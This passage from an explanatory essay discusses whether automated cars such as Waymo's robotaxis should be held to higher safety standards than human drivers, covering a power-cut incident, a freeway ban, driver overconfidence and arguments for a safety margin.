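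Automated cars can also cause harm without crashing. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, but some stopped and waited for remote staff who couldn't keep up. Slotkin considers the criticism unfair because nobody was injured and no car crashed. But a stopped car can hold up an ambulance, and if the patient died, no crash statistic would include the death. Koopman and Widen say that the robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's emergency services caused delays, but that none had definitively harmed anyone.

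The freeway ban was a reasonable response. The department had evidence of a repeated fault that one round of corrections had not fixed, and it restricted only the roads where the fault appeared. Waymo kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The ban may do some harm if passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway now ride with human drivers who are more dangerous, but nobody has good figures for that.

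### Why people ask more of machines

Slotkin's main explanation for the double standard is that nearly all drivers think they are better than average, which psychologists have found repeatedly across countries and decades. A driver who believes she is twice as safe as average puts her own risk at 50% of the average. A car that is 40% safer than average has 60% of the average risk, so she will see it as more dangerous than her own driving.

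This belief, which Slotkin calls an illusion, is partly compatible with the facts. No more than half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, but far more than half can have a crash rate below the average, because a small number of very dangerous drivers raise it. In the drunk-driving example, sober drivers drive 98% of the miles, and their death rate is 61% of the average. They are right to want more than "safer than average" for themselves, though many surely overestimate how much safer they are.

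People also judge risks by how frightening they are. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* contrasts the dread of nuclear accidents with the casual acceptance of road deaths. Some people also readily blame the machine. In June 2026 a Waymo car hit a motorcyclist in London, and many people who saw a photograph online took it as proof that automated cars are dangerous. A person was driving at the time, as Waymo told O'Malley (*Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style … hellscape*, 2026). But O'Malley overstates the safety of robotaxis when he writes that "nobody is dying or getting hurt", because Waymo's figures include about 183 crashes in which somebody was hurt.

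People can have good reasons, not just biases, for demanding an extra margin of safety. A software fault can affect thousands of cars on the same day, whereas a driver's mistake affects one. Estimates of a fleet's safety are also uncertain, so a regulator who wants to be confident that the fleet is safer than human drivers should require a measured advantage well above zero. Better evidence should shrink the part of the margin that covers this uncertainty.

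Reimer wants a much larger margin. He accepts human drivers as a starting point but told Sataua that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand. One order of magnitude would mean 90% fewer crashes. Waymo meets that standard for serious-injury crashes, with 95% fewer, but not for all injury crashes, with 82% fewer. If regulators held back its expansion on city streets until it reached 90% for all injury crashes, human drivers would cover many of the miles its cars would have driven, with 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile by Waymo's figures.
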